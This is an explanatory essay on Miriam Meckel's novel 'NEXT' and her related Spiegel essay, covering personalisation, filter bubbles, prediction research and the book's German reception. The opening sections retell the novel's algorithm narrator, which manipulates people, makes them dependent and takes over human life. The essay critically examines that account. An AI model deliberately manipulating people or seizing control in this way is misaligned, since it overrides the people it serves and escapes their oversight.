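# Miriam Meckel's "NEXT" (2011) and its warning that algorithms will replace human judgment

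## What kind of book is "NEXT", and who tells the story?

*NEXT: Erinnerungen an eine Zukunft ohne uns* ("Memories of a Future Without Us") is a 2011 book by the German journalist and communication scholar Miriam Meckel. It describes a distant future in which software has learned to predict people, then absorbed them, and finally dispensed with their bodies. Two narrators, a personal algorithm that once served a single user and one last human, look back on how this happened. Strictly, an algorithm is a finite list of instructions for solving a problem, but in the book and in the German press debate of those years, the word also covers any large software system that sorts, recommends or decides.

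Meckel worked as a presenter, reporter and editor for the broadcasters ARD, VOX and RTL before she became a professor at Münster in 1999, according to the World Economic Forum's *Miriam Meckel* profile. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Miriam Meckel* page, she became state secretary and government spokeswoman in North Rhine-Westphalia in 2001, took on responsibility there for Europe, international affairs and media in 2002, and took up a chair in corporate communication at St. Gallen in Switzerland in 2005. Two of her earlier books dealt with overload. *Das Glück der Unerreichbarkeit* ("The Happiness of Being Beyond Reach", 2007) is about the strain of constant availability, and the bestseller *Brief an mein Leben* ("Letter to My Life", 2010) is about her own burnout.

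Rowohlt published the hardcover, Meckel's *Next* (2011), on 15 September 2011 and a 320-page paperback, Meckel's *NEXT* (2013), on 2 January 2013. Meckel's *Weltkurzsichtigkeit* (2011), an essay in the magazine *Der Spiegel*, appeared four days after the hardcover. In the essay she argues in her own name that personalised software is removing chance from people's lives, while in the book she speaks through narrators.

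The publisher called the book a "Gedankenspiel", a thought experiment, and the label fits well. The algorithm's opening chapters have no dialogue and no named characters. Each is two or three pages long, has a single keyword as its heading ("recognise", "think", "irritation", "source code", "status update"), and reads like a memoir or a speech to the defeated. Peters (2013), in *Against the Tide*, a collection of portraits of critics of digitalisation, describes how the book's design matches its subject. Tiny zeros and ones form the letters of the title, a network of linked terms replaces the usual outline, and each chapter heading appears first as a barcode. Yet this science fiction also resembles a professor's essay. The narrator gives real dates and product names, and adds a numbered note to the end of its boastful list of fields that algorithms have taken over.

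### The algorithm's account

In the first chapter of Meckel's *NEXT* (2013), the algorithm addresses a human as "du", the familiar "you". It tells the person that they look sad today and would do better to come to terms with things. It calls itself Legion, the demon's name in the Gospel of Mark, and lists what it knows about the person: reading and eating habits, shoe size, the colours of their clothes, credit card numbers, and the details on till receipts. It orders whatever the person needs without asking first.

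The narrator, an algorithm, says everything began when algorithms applied their full computing capacity to all of people's personal data. From then on it knew where its human was at every second, and it had a revelation: "du bist berechenbar durch mich". *Berechenbar* means both "calculable" and "predictable". The noun *Berechenbarkeit*, for which the closest English word is "calculability", is Meckel's central term. The narrator immediately puns on the verb inside it, *rechnen*. The human had allowed the algorithm to "mit dir rechnen", which means both to calculate with you and to count on you. The algorithm treats this permission as permanently binding on that human and on every life to come.

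The algorithms next started a "new internet" built on their recommender systems, software that predicts from past behaviour what a person will like and shows that first. Humans were the only "Unsicherheitsfaktor", or source of uncertainty, in this system and kept getting in the way. So the algorithms set about what the narrator calls the "global destruction of the human individual and its identity". At this stage they did so by keeping the best parts of people and throwing out the rest, which a later chapter describes as indecision, ambivalence and undirected feeling. A few "digital refusers" held out for a while before they gave up. The narrator covers them in a few sentences, without saying how they fought or why they lost.

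The narrator, an algorithm, gives far more space to the puzzle of why its main user forgot about it for hours, sometimes days. It took a long time to find out that he was doing what he called reading. The algorithm thought that reading meant looking at a recommendation and then ordering something, accepting a friend request or watching a video. But this user sat in an armchair or lay on the sofa with a stack of paper, hardly moving except to turn a page now and then, and got up only for the bathroom or the fridge. There was almost no behaviour to record, and the algorithms could not see into the paper. The narrator wondered what could be more fascinating than responding to perfect suggestions. It concludes that the user's absorption was exactly the state of mind to aim for, and that algorithms had to take possession of "this time and this space".

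The algorithms at first wrongly assumed that people were attracted to books as objects, so they helped to build a digital substitute, the Kindle, which appeared in November 2007 with under two gigabytes of memory. The narrator thinks people heard "kindly" in the name, but it prefers the verb "to kindle", to set alight, because the device set fire to humanity's literary culture. The Kindle let the algorithms slip unnoticed into the store of human writing, but they still lacked what the narrator calls the source code of reading, whatever it was in a story that held people.

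The narrator compares the breakthrough, the "decoding of human storytelling", to a Trojan horse and to the Allied decryption of the German Enigma machine. After some trial and error, algorithms passed for first-rate storytellers, and readers could no longer tell whether a text came from a person or a computer. The narrator remembers this as a sublime moment ("for us, not so much for them"). The algorithms then worked on texts that did not draw on human thought or creativity, to become independent of people and make people dependent on them.

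The narrator says it could set out the steps of the "many multivariate analyses" by which the algorithms took over, but that it makes no difference now. "NEXT" therefore gives no mechanism for the step on which the whole takeover depends. A novelist may leave that out, but the gap matters to a reader who wants to use the book as a forecast.

The excerpt's last episode is about knowledge. With terabytes of data on how different age groups and cohorts behaved, the algorithms could build a model of anything, and they looked back in disbelief at people's fondness for theories. People had thought that intuition, expertise, tradition and social norms were enough for great results, and had sometimes ignored the statistics. The algorithms taught them that theory is nothing more than a legend, and corrected them by taking over one field after another: the credit card business, share trading, the traffic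 system, semantic search and the empirical sciences.

### How far to trust the narrator

Most of the comedy in these pages comes from the narrator's manners. It assures us that it was always a pleasure to serve, and that it was simply being nice when it turned its models into little texts that people could follow. It confesses to having destroyed human identity on purpose, then says it feels much better for having admitted it. It complains that people showed only overexcited enthusiasm for their digital tools where respect was due, and says it would probably have been quite disappointed if it had ever had the chance to experience feelings. One chapter begins and ends with the same wounded sentence: they thought I could not think.

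The narrator's explanations contradict each other. It says that the algorithms "had no alternative", but also that they acted deliberately to secure their power. It says that they had not originally planned to push humans aside, and that they made people dependent for no important reason, just to make things easier for themselves. At one point it suggests that humans stepped back on purpose because they knew they could not keep up, but a few lines later it rejects this and says they never understood what was happening. It calls people digital dinosaurs and mocks them for believing themselves the final product of evolution, then shows the same vanity by announcing that algorithms were evolution's real purpose.

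The narrator loses its poise only over the limits of its own knowledge. While analysing language-learning software, it discovered that adults almost never master a language they did not learn as children. It concluded that something in the brain must change over a lifetime, so the brain is not a processor that always runs the same way. It admits that the algorithms will never know whether they captured every variety of human storytelling. It considers the unprovability that logicians have found in powerful formal systems, but sets this aside because it is troubled by ordinary uncertainty, which human users brought into the models and which disturbs their operation.

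"NEXT" is more than a story of machines seizing power, because its narrator claims that "their ignorance", not technology, is the reason people did not survive. It also excuses the algorithms, on the grounds that human programmers never taught them to recognise their limitations or respect boundaries. The excuse is self-serving, but it is close to something Meckel had written in earnest. Peters quotes her 2007 book on availability as holding that "technologies cannot take over any responsibility", so the fault lies in how people use them. The narrator's self-defence can therefore also be read as Meckel's accusation against her readers, who still have time to learn.

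The narrator also mentions, in three short sentences, that the algorithms had factions. It belonged to the determinists, while others wanted to run the "system update" as a kind of open-source process that would integrate humans more openly. Its only argument against them is "It could not have worked that way." But if a rival plan existed, the narrator's own evidence shows that its claim of no alternative is false, and the future in the book was one of several that the same technology allowed. Meckel does not develop the other plan in these chapters, but I still read much of the narrator's talk of necessity as the winning side's version of events.

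### The last human and the end of the body

The information about the second narrator and about how the algorithm's account ends comes from a summary by Peters, who admires the book. The wording of the English version of his chapter needs some care, because it has the "glorious" destruction of the individual where the paperback has "global". Judging by the page numbers he cites, the algorithm narrates roughly the first half of the book and the human the second.

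In his summary, the algorithm starts by collecting people's preferences, convictions and quirks. It then has chips and tiny SIM cards implanted in their brains, and writes software to capture guilt, love, envy and greed, and even coincidence and free will. Illness and accidents still spoil its calculations, and its solution is to get rid of the human body altogether. But at the end of its monologue it receives one error message after another, because residues of the "human legacy" are still at work in the system. This bears out the doubt in the early chapters, since the algorithm absorbed the source of its uncertainty along with everything else.

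The last human's mind is already so entangled with the network that he is about to take the final step and give up his body. He is not sure he still has one. When he touches the grain of a wooden table, he cannot tell whether he feels it or the system is computing the sensation from stored records of earlier contact. He fears he may be only "a grey mass of brain cells in a nutrient solution".

His monologue is largely a list of what people have lost. Nobody can forget any more because the network keeps everything, and he says that "forgetting must have been something beautiful". Secrets are gone, and people themselves erased the line between private and public by entering more and more of their data. He recalls becoming more and more his digital profile. He no longer needs to be in any particular place, and though he considers this a liberation, he would give a good deal to have to locate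 himself just once. He says language has become rigid too, because people who cannot hold things in their hands lose some of their understanding of what words mean.

Each step on the way there looked reasonable. As Peters retells it, medicine led with brain chips, implants to relieve Parkinson's disease and minute robots to monitor health. Finally, brain functions were transferred to hard disks, which made thought and knowledge immortal. People were enthusiastic, and "did not discuss sufficiently whether we really wanted what was doable". The human narrator thus nearly agrees with the algorithm that people failed to understand, though he says so with regret. He asks why they chose perfection and predictability, at which machines were bound to be better, instead of holding on to understanding, creativity and empathy.

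### Whose utopia?

Rowohlt advertised both editions as the design of a "Utopie", a world in which chance and human feelings no longer matter. An English reader would expect "dystopia". In the *Spiegel* essay that same month, Meckel used "utopia" in its hopeful sense, calling the promise of an open and equal debate online a "democratic utopia" and arguing that personalisation is breaking it. The publisher may have meant only an imagined society, good or bad, and the blurb later includes the question "at what price?"

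The word "utopia" fits better, however, when we consider who is speaking. For the algorithm, this world is fully a utopia, a "success story" in which everything can be analysed and predicted. The last human is partly persuaded too. He has no illnesses, and by Peters's account he and his kind approach the final step confident and satisfied, troubled only when some fragment of bodily life surfaces from the archive.

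## How does Meckel think algorithms remove chance, judgment and individuality, and is she right?

The last human in "NEXT" asks too late why people chose predictability. In her *Spiegel* essay "Weltkurzsichtigkeit" ("world short-sightedness"), Meckel explains how she thinks this happens. She begins with three versions of the death of Narcissus, who in Greek myth fell in love with his own reflection. In the first, he stabs himself because his love is hopeless. In the second, a falling leaf distorts the reflection and he suddenly sees that he is ugly. In the third, he doesn't recognise the reflection as his own, tries to unite with it and drowns. She says software developers at Google, Facebook and other companies are now writing a new version, in which people die "the virtual death of calculability".

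### From clicks to citizens

Meckel starts by arguing that every click people make online, whether to post, shop, flirt or approve of a political comment, leaves a signal that software can evaluate. The software then projects what a person has done, wanted and loved into the future. People go along with this out of habit, and because something familiar is easier and less risky to choose than something unknown. The more often they choose the familiar, the more often the software suggests it, until, in Meckel's phrase, we become an endless "time loop of ourselves".

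A firm earns more the faster it matches a customer with the right book or song, so it has no reason to suggest anything outside the customer's calculated preferences. Surprise becomes "uneconomic", and people lose serendipity, the luck of finding something valuable they were not looking for.

Meckel compares the internet to a lens between us and the world. The lens curves further as our short-sightedness gets worse, until it becomes a concave mirror and we believe that we are what the recommender systems have calculated. She calls this the "digital Narcissus". She also sees a political consequence, because citizens have a duty to inform themselves and join in public debate, and for that they need a picture of the world that they at least partly share. Personalisation breaks up that picture, so she concludes that "the calculated person can no longer be a citizen".

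Meckel also thinks the danger is our own predictability, whereas people used to fear unpredictable machines, such as the replicants of science fiction. In her view, this danger comes from software that works unnoticed rather than from hostile hardware.

Others were already discussing much of this in 2011. Meckel credits the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein with the image of the echo chamber. Her argument is also close to that of the activist Eli Pariser, whose book *The Filter Bubble* came out that May, but she does not name him. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, a review of the debate, quotes his definition of the bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us". It also quotes Nicholas Negroponte, who in 1995 looked forward to much the same thing, a personal newspaper "printed in an edition of one".

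The two metaphors describe different causes. In *Algorithmen und Meinungsbildung* ("Algorithms and the Formation of Opinion", 2017), Zweig, Deussen and Krafft use "filter bubble" for what happens when software mostly suggests topics a person already likes, and "echo chamber" for a circle of friends who mostly agree. People formed echo chambers long before recommender systems existed, but software can reinforce them by suggesting new friends who resemble the old ones.

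Meckel's essay conflates three claims that need different evidence: that people are predictable, that feeds narrow what they see, and that their judgment declines. Any one could be true without the others. A man who has read the same newspaper for forty years is very predictable, but the newspaper still shows him things he did not ask for.

### The loop in numbers

The feedback loop can enlarge an early lead in a reader's click record. Suppose a reader has clicked six items on topic A and four on topic B, and from now on clicks whatever the software shows. If 80% of the items shown come from the leading topic, A's share of all clicks rises from 60% to 70% (14 of 20) after ten more clicks and to 73% (22 of 30) after twenty. After *n* more clicks, the share is (6 + 0.8*n*) / (10 + *n*), which tends to 80%.

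The table compares this rule with two others.

| How the software fills the slots | Start | After 10 clicks | After 20 clicks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past clicks | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% from the leading topic | 60% | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| As above, but a fifth of slots at random | 60% | 67% | 69% | 74% |

The 74% is the sum of 64 percentage points from the four fifths of slots that follow the 80% rule and 10 from the random fifth, which splits evenly between A and B.

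Meckel's essay makes two predictions, and the table shows that they require different software. In her "time loop", a person stays as they were, which happens when software shows topics in proportion to past clicks. In her image of an ever more curved lens, a person's view keeps narrowing, which happens only if the software favours the leading topic beyond its share of past clicks. Even then, the narrowing stops at the level the designer chose, and the lens becomes a mirror only if the software shows nothing but topic A.

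The example also supports her in a way she does not mention. This reader has no preference about what to click, yet software that predicts "the next click will be on A" is right 80% of the time because it controls what the reader can click on. A company could take that figure as proof that it understands its customer. When the same system predicts behaviour and arranges the choices, it creates part of the predictability it measures.

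Chance does not disappear from such a loop either. If the software draws items at random in proportion to past clicks, the average reader stays at 60%, but individual readers drift up or down depending on which items come up early, and then settle there, where they can remain for years. mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 7* (2012), a blogger's notes on a lecture about recommender systems, includes a class question about whether items shown at the start get an unfair advantage, so that some become popular by luck.

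Her claim that surprise is uneconomic is too strong. A firm whose system shows a reader only A learns nothing more about the reader's interest in B, and it never finds out whether the reader would like topic C better than either. To learn this, it has to show some items whose success it can't predict, which engineers call exploration. Some of those items will fail and lose the firm clicks today, but the results help it make better matches later. A firm that thinks beyond the next sale therefore has an economic reason to include some surprise.

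In an interview published by bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, an expert points out that the wish to be surprised is partly predictable, so data analysis can identify customers who enjoy surprise and offer them the unexpected. Meckel could reply that a planned surprise is not chance. But she values chance in the essay because it brings us into contact with things "we did not know we would like or need", and a good recommendation can do that.

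There is some evidence that recommendations can broaden what people choose. GroupLens' *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity* describes a study, presented in 2014, that followed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, over time. The researchers asked whether the films the site recommended, and the films people watched, became more alike as users rated more of them. They expected recommendations to narrow users' viewing, but found that taking them made it more diverse. The study was observational, so people who follow recommendations may have been more adventurous to begin with. Films are also an easier case than politics, where people may not welcome recommendations from outside their usual range.

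### What Google changed in December 2009

Meckel dates the start of the "dying" to the end of 2009, when, she writes, Google moved from PageRank, which was standardised for everyone, to personalised search. Before that, everybody who searched for "Finanzkrise" (financial crisis) got the same results. Afterwards, a writer critical of capitalism would tend to see commentary critical of capitalism, a hedge fund manager would see news about hedge funds, and a private investor would get investment tips.

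PageRank is a score for web pages based on the links between them. Zweig and colleagues explain it through an imaginary user who wanders the web at random. At each step, the user has an 85% chance of following a link on the current page, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the user would spend on it. A page scores highly if many others link to it, or if it has only a few links but they come from high-scoring pages.

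Google kept this score when it personalized results for everyone in 2009. Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results*, written on the day of the change, describes an adjustment on top of the existing ranking. If someone often clicks on Amazon in their results, Amazon gets a boost and may rise to the first page for searches where it had nearly ranked there. Google still applies its other ranking factors, so the same person does not get Amazon when looking for a plumber. By 2017, according to Zweig and colleagues, PageRank was one of about 200 properties Google used to sort results.

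Google now extended personalised results to everyone. It had previously offered them to people who signed in and opted in, and had sometimes adjusted results to a user's previous query. eWeek reported that for users who had not signed in, Google would link up to 180 days of searches and clicks to an anonymous cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. Those users could turn the feature off, but they could not see the history Google was using.

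Meckel is therefore wrong that personalisation replaced a common ranking, and she exaggerates how uniform the results had been before. Her complaint that this happened without people's consent and almost without their noticing is stronger. Google made personalisation the default, and the notice was a small link on the results page. A Google product manager assured Search Engine Land that the company wanted "variety of sources and opinions" in the results. But Google would not say what share of searches it personalised or how many links changed, so no public figures in 2011 supported either Meckel's alarm or Google's reassurance.

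### Twenty data points

Meckel writes that "twenty data points are enough" to predict many of our preferences, wishes and behaviours, but she gives no source. The closest match is a claim about Hunch, an American website. When it launched, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that users could answer as many as 1,500 questions about themselves, and that the site then compared them with similar people to advise them on what dog to buy or which Orwell novel to read. In a lecture that mathbabe wrote up in October 2012, Hunch's co-founder Matt Gattis said that the site could ask a user only 20 questions and predict their other answers with 80% accuracy. The lecture came a year after Meckel's essay, and nothing shows that she had Hunch in mind, but the company may well have been quoting the figure earlier.

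Gattis also explained Hunch's method, which gives "calculability" an exact meaning. Hunch represented each user and each item by a list of about 100 numbers. To predict how much a user would like an item, the software multiplied the two lists number by number and added up the results. No one chose what the numbers stood for. The software adjusted them until its predictions were as close as possible to the answers it already had, and one of the most important numbers often turned out to track whether the user was a man or a woman.

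The claim behind the figure is narrower than Meckel's. Hunch's team had looked for "extremely informative" questions, such as whether a person is competitive or introverted, and users answered them voluntarily. Twenty such answers carry far more information than twenty clicks. Most of the questions also had yes-or-no answers, so blind guessing gets half of them right, and always guessing the more common answer does better. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 80% came from knowing the individual. Gattis himself listed changing preferences as one problem for a simpler prediction method. Someone who buys a printer on eBay wants ink only for a short time, and a model that treats tastes as fixed will get this wrong.

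Pariser used a different number, and the two are easy to confuse. The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), a review of his book, reports that Google considered 57 data points before showing a user any results. That figure is the number of inputs to the ranking, not a measure of how well Google could predict anyone.

Stronger evidence on prediction came after Meckel's essay. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted personal traits from the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly distinguished them 85% of the time. The figure was 88% for a gay and a straight man, and 95% for a black and a white American. The model was much weaker on personality and life satisfaction. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement,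 its estimates correlated with people's test scores at 0.43 for openness to new experience and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

So Meckel was right that modest digital traces reveal a lot, including things people may want to keep private. But telling apart two people from opposite groups is easier than predicting what a particular person will do next. The researchers did not test that kind of prediction, so their results support a claim about group membership more than a claim about the future.

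### How different are people's results and feeds?

Pariser's best-known evidence was a pair of screenshots showing clearly different results for two friends who had searched Google for "Egypt". The journalist Jacob Weisberg ran a similar test with five people for *Slate* and found that their results were much alike. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) recounts both tests and sets out four conditions for a filter bubble to harm society: software must personalise heavily, people's results must hardly overlap, the content must be political and one-sided, and those people must rarely use other sources.

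They tested the first two conditions before the German federal election of September 2017. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched Google and Google News every four hours for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians, then sent the first page of results to a server. More than 1,500 people contributed over eight million records in five weeks. Because the plug-in ran in the volunteers' own browsers, Google could personalise the results as it normally would.

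The German report, *Wer sieht was?* ("Who Sees What?"; Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), found that in Google searches for politicians, two people's lists differed on average in only one or two of about nine ordinary results. In searches for parties they differed in three or four, but much of this was because Google showed people the websites of local party branches. Once the researchers allowed for that, one or two differences remained. A few users had very different lists, most likely because they had set Google to another language. The researchers concluded that Google's results gave no basis for a filter bubble in Pariser's sense.

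That seriously weakens Meckel's example but doesn't refute it. The volunteers selected themselves, and the study was a snapshot of one search engine. More importantly, a search for a party's name has obvious answers. Over half of the results for parties were websites or social media profiles that the parties controlled, which leaves little room for personalisation. "Finanzkrise" has no official website, so its results could vary more from person to person.

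Other audits of search engines mostly find modest differences between users' results. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) cites an early measurement in which personalisation changed 11.7% of Google's results on average, with location as an important cause. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches on the Israel-Palestine conflict, found tailored results. It also reviews earlier work, in which some older studies found no significant personalisation by political profile, while more recent ones suggest that a user's political leaning can affect the slant of the results, especially in the top news listings. Meckel's hedge fund manager and her critic of capitalism may now see slightly more different results than the German study implies, but most of their results would still be the same.

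Social media feeds are a harder test because they don't start from a common list of answers. Zweig and colleagues described a sports fan whose feed, if it is strongly personalised, might eventually contain only sport, while a newspaper would still show him other subjects. They added that no study had yet shown that algorithms were enclosing people in denser bubbles. In a talk the same year, *Bots, Fake News oder Parteiwerbung* ("Bots, Fake News or Party Advertising"), Zweig (2017) contrasted two German studies. One found that polarisation rose with heavier social media use among people without the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate that gives access to university. The other found that Germans used very diverse media and that social media had rather little influence on their opinions.

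Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran a larger experiment during the 2020 US election, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They found that the median user got about half of their feed from politically like-minded sources and about 15% from sources on the other side. Users had chosen many of these friends and pages themselves, so software does not account for the whole imbalance. The researchers then cut like-minded content by about a third for some of the 23,377 participants over three months. This had no measurable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes they tracked. Feeds can evidently be lopsided without changing opinions much, at least over a few months and among adults with settled views.

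### Does judgment wither?

The claim that matters most to Meckel has less support than her others. She writes that if we switched personalisation off, we might drown in information because we have long since forgotten how to decide what is relevant. She states this as fact, without evidence. Studies of search results and political attitudes cannot settle it, because a person can keep the same opinions while getting worse at forming new ones. A proper test would give the same unsorted material to people who had relied on recommendations for a long time and people who had not, then compare how well they picked out what was relevant.

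Her position on individuality is also less clear than it looks. In the book, the algorithms destroy the individual, while in the essay she calls personalisation the "continuation of individualisation by other means" and says it leads to a society of individuals without community. She fears too little individuality in the book and too much in the essay. The way systems like Hunch work can reconcile these fears. The software gives each user different suggestions, but it calculates them from what similar people liked.

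Meckel's remedy is mild compared with her diagnosis. She wishes that we could "at least" choose between general and personalised use of the internet. Google search had offered that choice since the day of the 2009 change, and in 2022 Google still described some recommendations as available only to users who had "personal results turned on". It is reasonable to want the same choice in every feed. But a switch helps only people who think of using it. If Meckel is right about world short-sightedness, those who need it most are the least likely to do so, because, as she says, we can miss only what we know exists.

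Her closing image suggests something better, as she returns to Narcissus and wishes that a leaf would occasionally fall on the smooth surface of our mirrors. A leaf falls without anyone asking for it. The random slots in the invented example also appear unrequested, and they lower the leading topic's eventual share from 80% to 74%.

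## How did German reviewers and critics respond?

When "NEXT" came out in September 2011, the German press had been arguing about algorithms for almost two years. Frank Schirrmacher, a publisher of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), had started much of that argument with *Payback* (2009), a book about people losing control of their thoughts to computers. In *Total berechenbar?* ("Totally Calculable?"), the science journalist Christoph Drösser (2016) describes blaming "the algorithms" for the world's ills as a German speciality, and thinks Schirrmacher is mostly responsible.

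Drösser thinks Schirrmacher deliberately made the algorithm his villain rather than the computer. Readers know that a computer, like a hammer, is a tool that people can use well or badly. An algorithm could be presented as something worse, a logical principle that infects people's thinking until they believe everything is calculable and make themselves calculable too. This idea is very close to Meckel's *Berechenbarkeit* (calculability), but Drösser is summarizing two of Schirrmacher's books, and the second, *Ego*, appeared in 2013, two years after *NEXT*.

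Drösser complains that Schirrmacher hardly explained what an algorithm is, and he tries to make particular programs less mysterious. For example, a supermarket chain's program for identifying pregnant customers, which sounds like espionage, only checks each customer's purchases and flags her if she has bought certain products. This is a useful correction, but the chain still finds out who is pregnant, and Meckel would object to that however simple the method.

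Martina Mahnke's *Der Algorithmus, bei dem man mit muss?* (2015) traces the press debate to Eli Pariser instead. Her rough search of German daily newspapers' online archives in February 2015 found more than 1,300 articles containing the word "Algorithmus". That count shows only how common the word had become, but some of the headlines she quotes are hostile, such as one in *Die Zeit* in 2012 about four "sheriffs" (Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Google) who were censoring the world.

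Suspicion of algorithms is no longer specifically German. NPR's *How 'algorithm' got its name from a 9th-century Persian mathematician* (2026) describes "algorithm" as a simple word that has "developed a sinister connotation" and notes that Pope Leo XIV used it 19 times in his first encyclical.

### The reviews of autumn 2011

In his portrait of Meckel, Peters quotes four reviews of "NEXT", an interview and a blog post, using at most two sentences from each. These excerpts show what only a few people thought and can't represent German critics in general.

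Reviewers disagreed about how well the book reads. Hamann, in *Die Zeit*, found that Meckel had handled her subject "entertainingly and convincingly". Linß, on the radio station Deutschlandradio Kultur, thought the book "not very gripping", and Krauter, on its sister station Deutschlandfunk, warned that it was "not a light diet". All three reactions are understandable, because the book is a three-hundred-page monologue that is funny if you enjoy the algorithm's vanity but may offer little to readers who want a plot.

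Most reviewers took the warning itself seriously. Krauter called the book "visionary" and thought it could galvanise people. Gramm, in the regional newspaper *Kieler Nachrichten*, valued it as a reflection on rapid social change and expected most readers to shudder at the loss of humanity. Geyer and Haas, who interviewed Meckel for the FAZ, wrote that her forecast of loss really does "make the blood freeze in your veins". These remarks convey how frightening the forecast is but offer no reason to believe it.

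Linß made the only objection to the content, saying it lacked a "constructive examination of technical media". Peters dismisses this as an example of how enthusiasm for technology can colour a reviewer's judgment. That is unfair to Linß, because someone can dislike digital media and still want to know what to do about them. When Peters later collects practical advice from the critics he discusses, he takes Meckel's from her 2007 book on constant availability.

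The press also read "NEXT" as a contribution to the algorithm debate. The FAZ ran its interview in a debate series, "Digitales Denken" ("Digital Thinking"), under the headline "Are we all turning into algorithms?" The blogger Bernet mentioned Pariser's filter bubble in the title of his post on Meckel six days after the book came out.

Some of the praise is weaker evidence than it seems. Peters quotes a bookshop in St. Gallen calling the book a "fascinating mind game", but the same words appear in the publisher's blurb, so this is advertising. He also says that hardly anyone contradicted the criticism in Meckel's books, and suggests this could mean general acceptance. But one of his four reviews is lukewarm, and the latest press article in his references dates from early November 2011, seven weeks after publication, which was too soon for critics who needed longer to reply.

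### Peters's "intellectual gamester"

Otto Peters, a theorist of distance education, had explored the new "learning spaces" of digital technology before he wrote portraits of twenty of its critics. Meckel's comes last, though the editors point out that the chapters have no obvious order. Peters gives each critic a label. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum is "the heretic", Schirrmacher is "the debate instigator" and Meckel is "the intellectual gamester", which in English suggests someone not quite serious. In *Gegen den Strom* (2013), a German edition for students at the distance-learning university in Hagen, she has the more flattering label "die Gedankenspielerin", a woman who plays through ideas.

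Peters admires Meckel for choosing fiction. He thinks Germans had little critical awareness of digitalisation, so a scholarly book would have reached few of them, while science fiction could reach people who would never read an academic book.

He raises the obvious objection that the book neither states its criticism openly nor supports it with evidence. He answers that "NEXT" works as a parable that shocks readers into forming their own critical thoughts, and that people hold on to attitudes they have worked out themselves more firmly than to information they are given. Meckel starts with what readers already know, such as shop recommendations, and gradually moves to what they would reject if she began with it, such as giving up the body. Throughout, readers wonder how far along they already are. Even those who find the last stage absurd, he says, must sense that we are getting closer to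 it.

This explains well why the book is persuasive, but also why readers should be careful. A gradual series of steps can make the last one feel close even if the earlier ones don't lead to it. Shops recommend books, but it doesn't follow that anyone will transfer a brain's functions to a hard disk. Peters misses this difference when he praises Meckel for suggesting where digitalisation "must necessarily lead us", because the claim of necessity in the book comes from the unreliable algorithm.

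Peters also admires Meckel for placing scientific findings in readers' thoughts "without them being actually aware of this". This is an odd way to praise a book that defends human judgment, since Meckel objects to recommender systems for influencing people who do not notice. Readers of the novel, though, have at least chosen it and can put it down.

Peters opens his collection with the novelist Martin Walser's motto that nothing is true any more without its opposite, and in the student edition he asks readers to assess how scientifically sound each critic's claims are. But his own chapter on Meckel hardly presents opposing views or assesses her claims. He writes that no other critic affects readers' feelings so deeply, and his evidence is a handful of press quotations.

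### Kathrin Passig and the algorithms under the bed

The writer Kathrin Passig, who also does some programming, responded to the whole genre of warnings about algorithms in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in January 2012. She suggested the title "Mum, there are algorithms under my bed" for her essay, but the newspaper called it "Warum wurde mir ausgerechnet das empfohlen?" ("Why Did They Recommend That to Me, of All Things?").

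In a passage that Mahnke quotes, Passig recalls that "Algorithmus" was once an innocent, slightly boring word, like "grammar" or "multiplication". Journalists used it only when something complicated was happening inside a computer and they preferred not to explain it. Markus Reinisch, a Bavarian schoolteacher, replied in *Die Veränderung des Sozialen durch Algorithmen* ("How Algorithms Change Social Life", 2019) that algorithms are now anything but boring, because they influence so many areas of life. Both can be right, since algorithms may matter far more than they used to even if using the word still explains as little as it did then.

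Passig returned to the subject in *50 Jahre Black Box* (2017) ("50 Years of the Black Box"), an essay in the journal *Merkur*. It gives three examples of the criticism she had written about in 2012. Schirrmacher had objected when authorities relied on simulations to ground Europe's air traffic after a volcanic eruption in Iceland. The media critic Geert Lovink had protested against "ruthless algorithms" in finance. Meckel had complained that the recommendations of Amazon, Facebook and iTunes lacked chance and unpredictability. Passig mentions Meckel as part of an earlier debate, without refuting her. Critics later turned to machine learning, in which software works out by trial and error how much weight to give each piece of information. Passig includes herself among the mystifiers, because in 2012 she had repeated the statement that Netflix's recommendation software had become a black box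 even to its developers.

She complains that critics say "algorithm" when they could usually just say "software", which sounds less sinister and reminds people of dusty floppy disks. She notes that, in its strict sense, "algorithm" fits the instructions for an IKEA shelf better than the large systems that critics attack, but admits that protesting against a change in the language is futile. The media scholar Sprenger also objects to overuse of the term, but adds that only an exact definition makes the effects of algorithms visible.

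This complaint applies to Meckel only in part. In her *Spiegel* essay, she does define algorithms, as calculation models turned into a computer program. But her definition is so close to "software" that one could swap the words throughout without making the argument better or worse, though it would sound less frightening. Meckel has a better reason to use "algorithm" in the book, where the algorithm is a character and "I am your personal algorithm" sounds more menacing than "I am your personal software" would.

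### Is an old worry a false one?

Passig's *Merkur* essay is mainly about history. Articles from 2016 warned that people "no longer" understood their software, as if they had understood it until recently. She first planned to call her essay "30 Years of the Black Box", because the moderator of a 1987 debate in *Der Spiegel* had already said that programmers often could not understand their own programs. But then she kept finding older examples.

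Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to incomprehensible programs in 1976. He wrote that teams build large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers have moved on by the time a system is ready. In 1967 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky compared a program to a small society of processes whose interactions its programmer can rarely foresee in full. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might not understand a machine until long after it had done its work, when criticism would be too late.

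A program doesn't have to be large to be hard to understand. Weizenbaum thought that nobody could understand GLOBUS, a 1980s simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code. The average iPhone app in 2013 had five times as many. Passig concludes that there never was a time of fully transparent software to return to.

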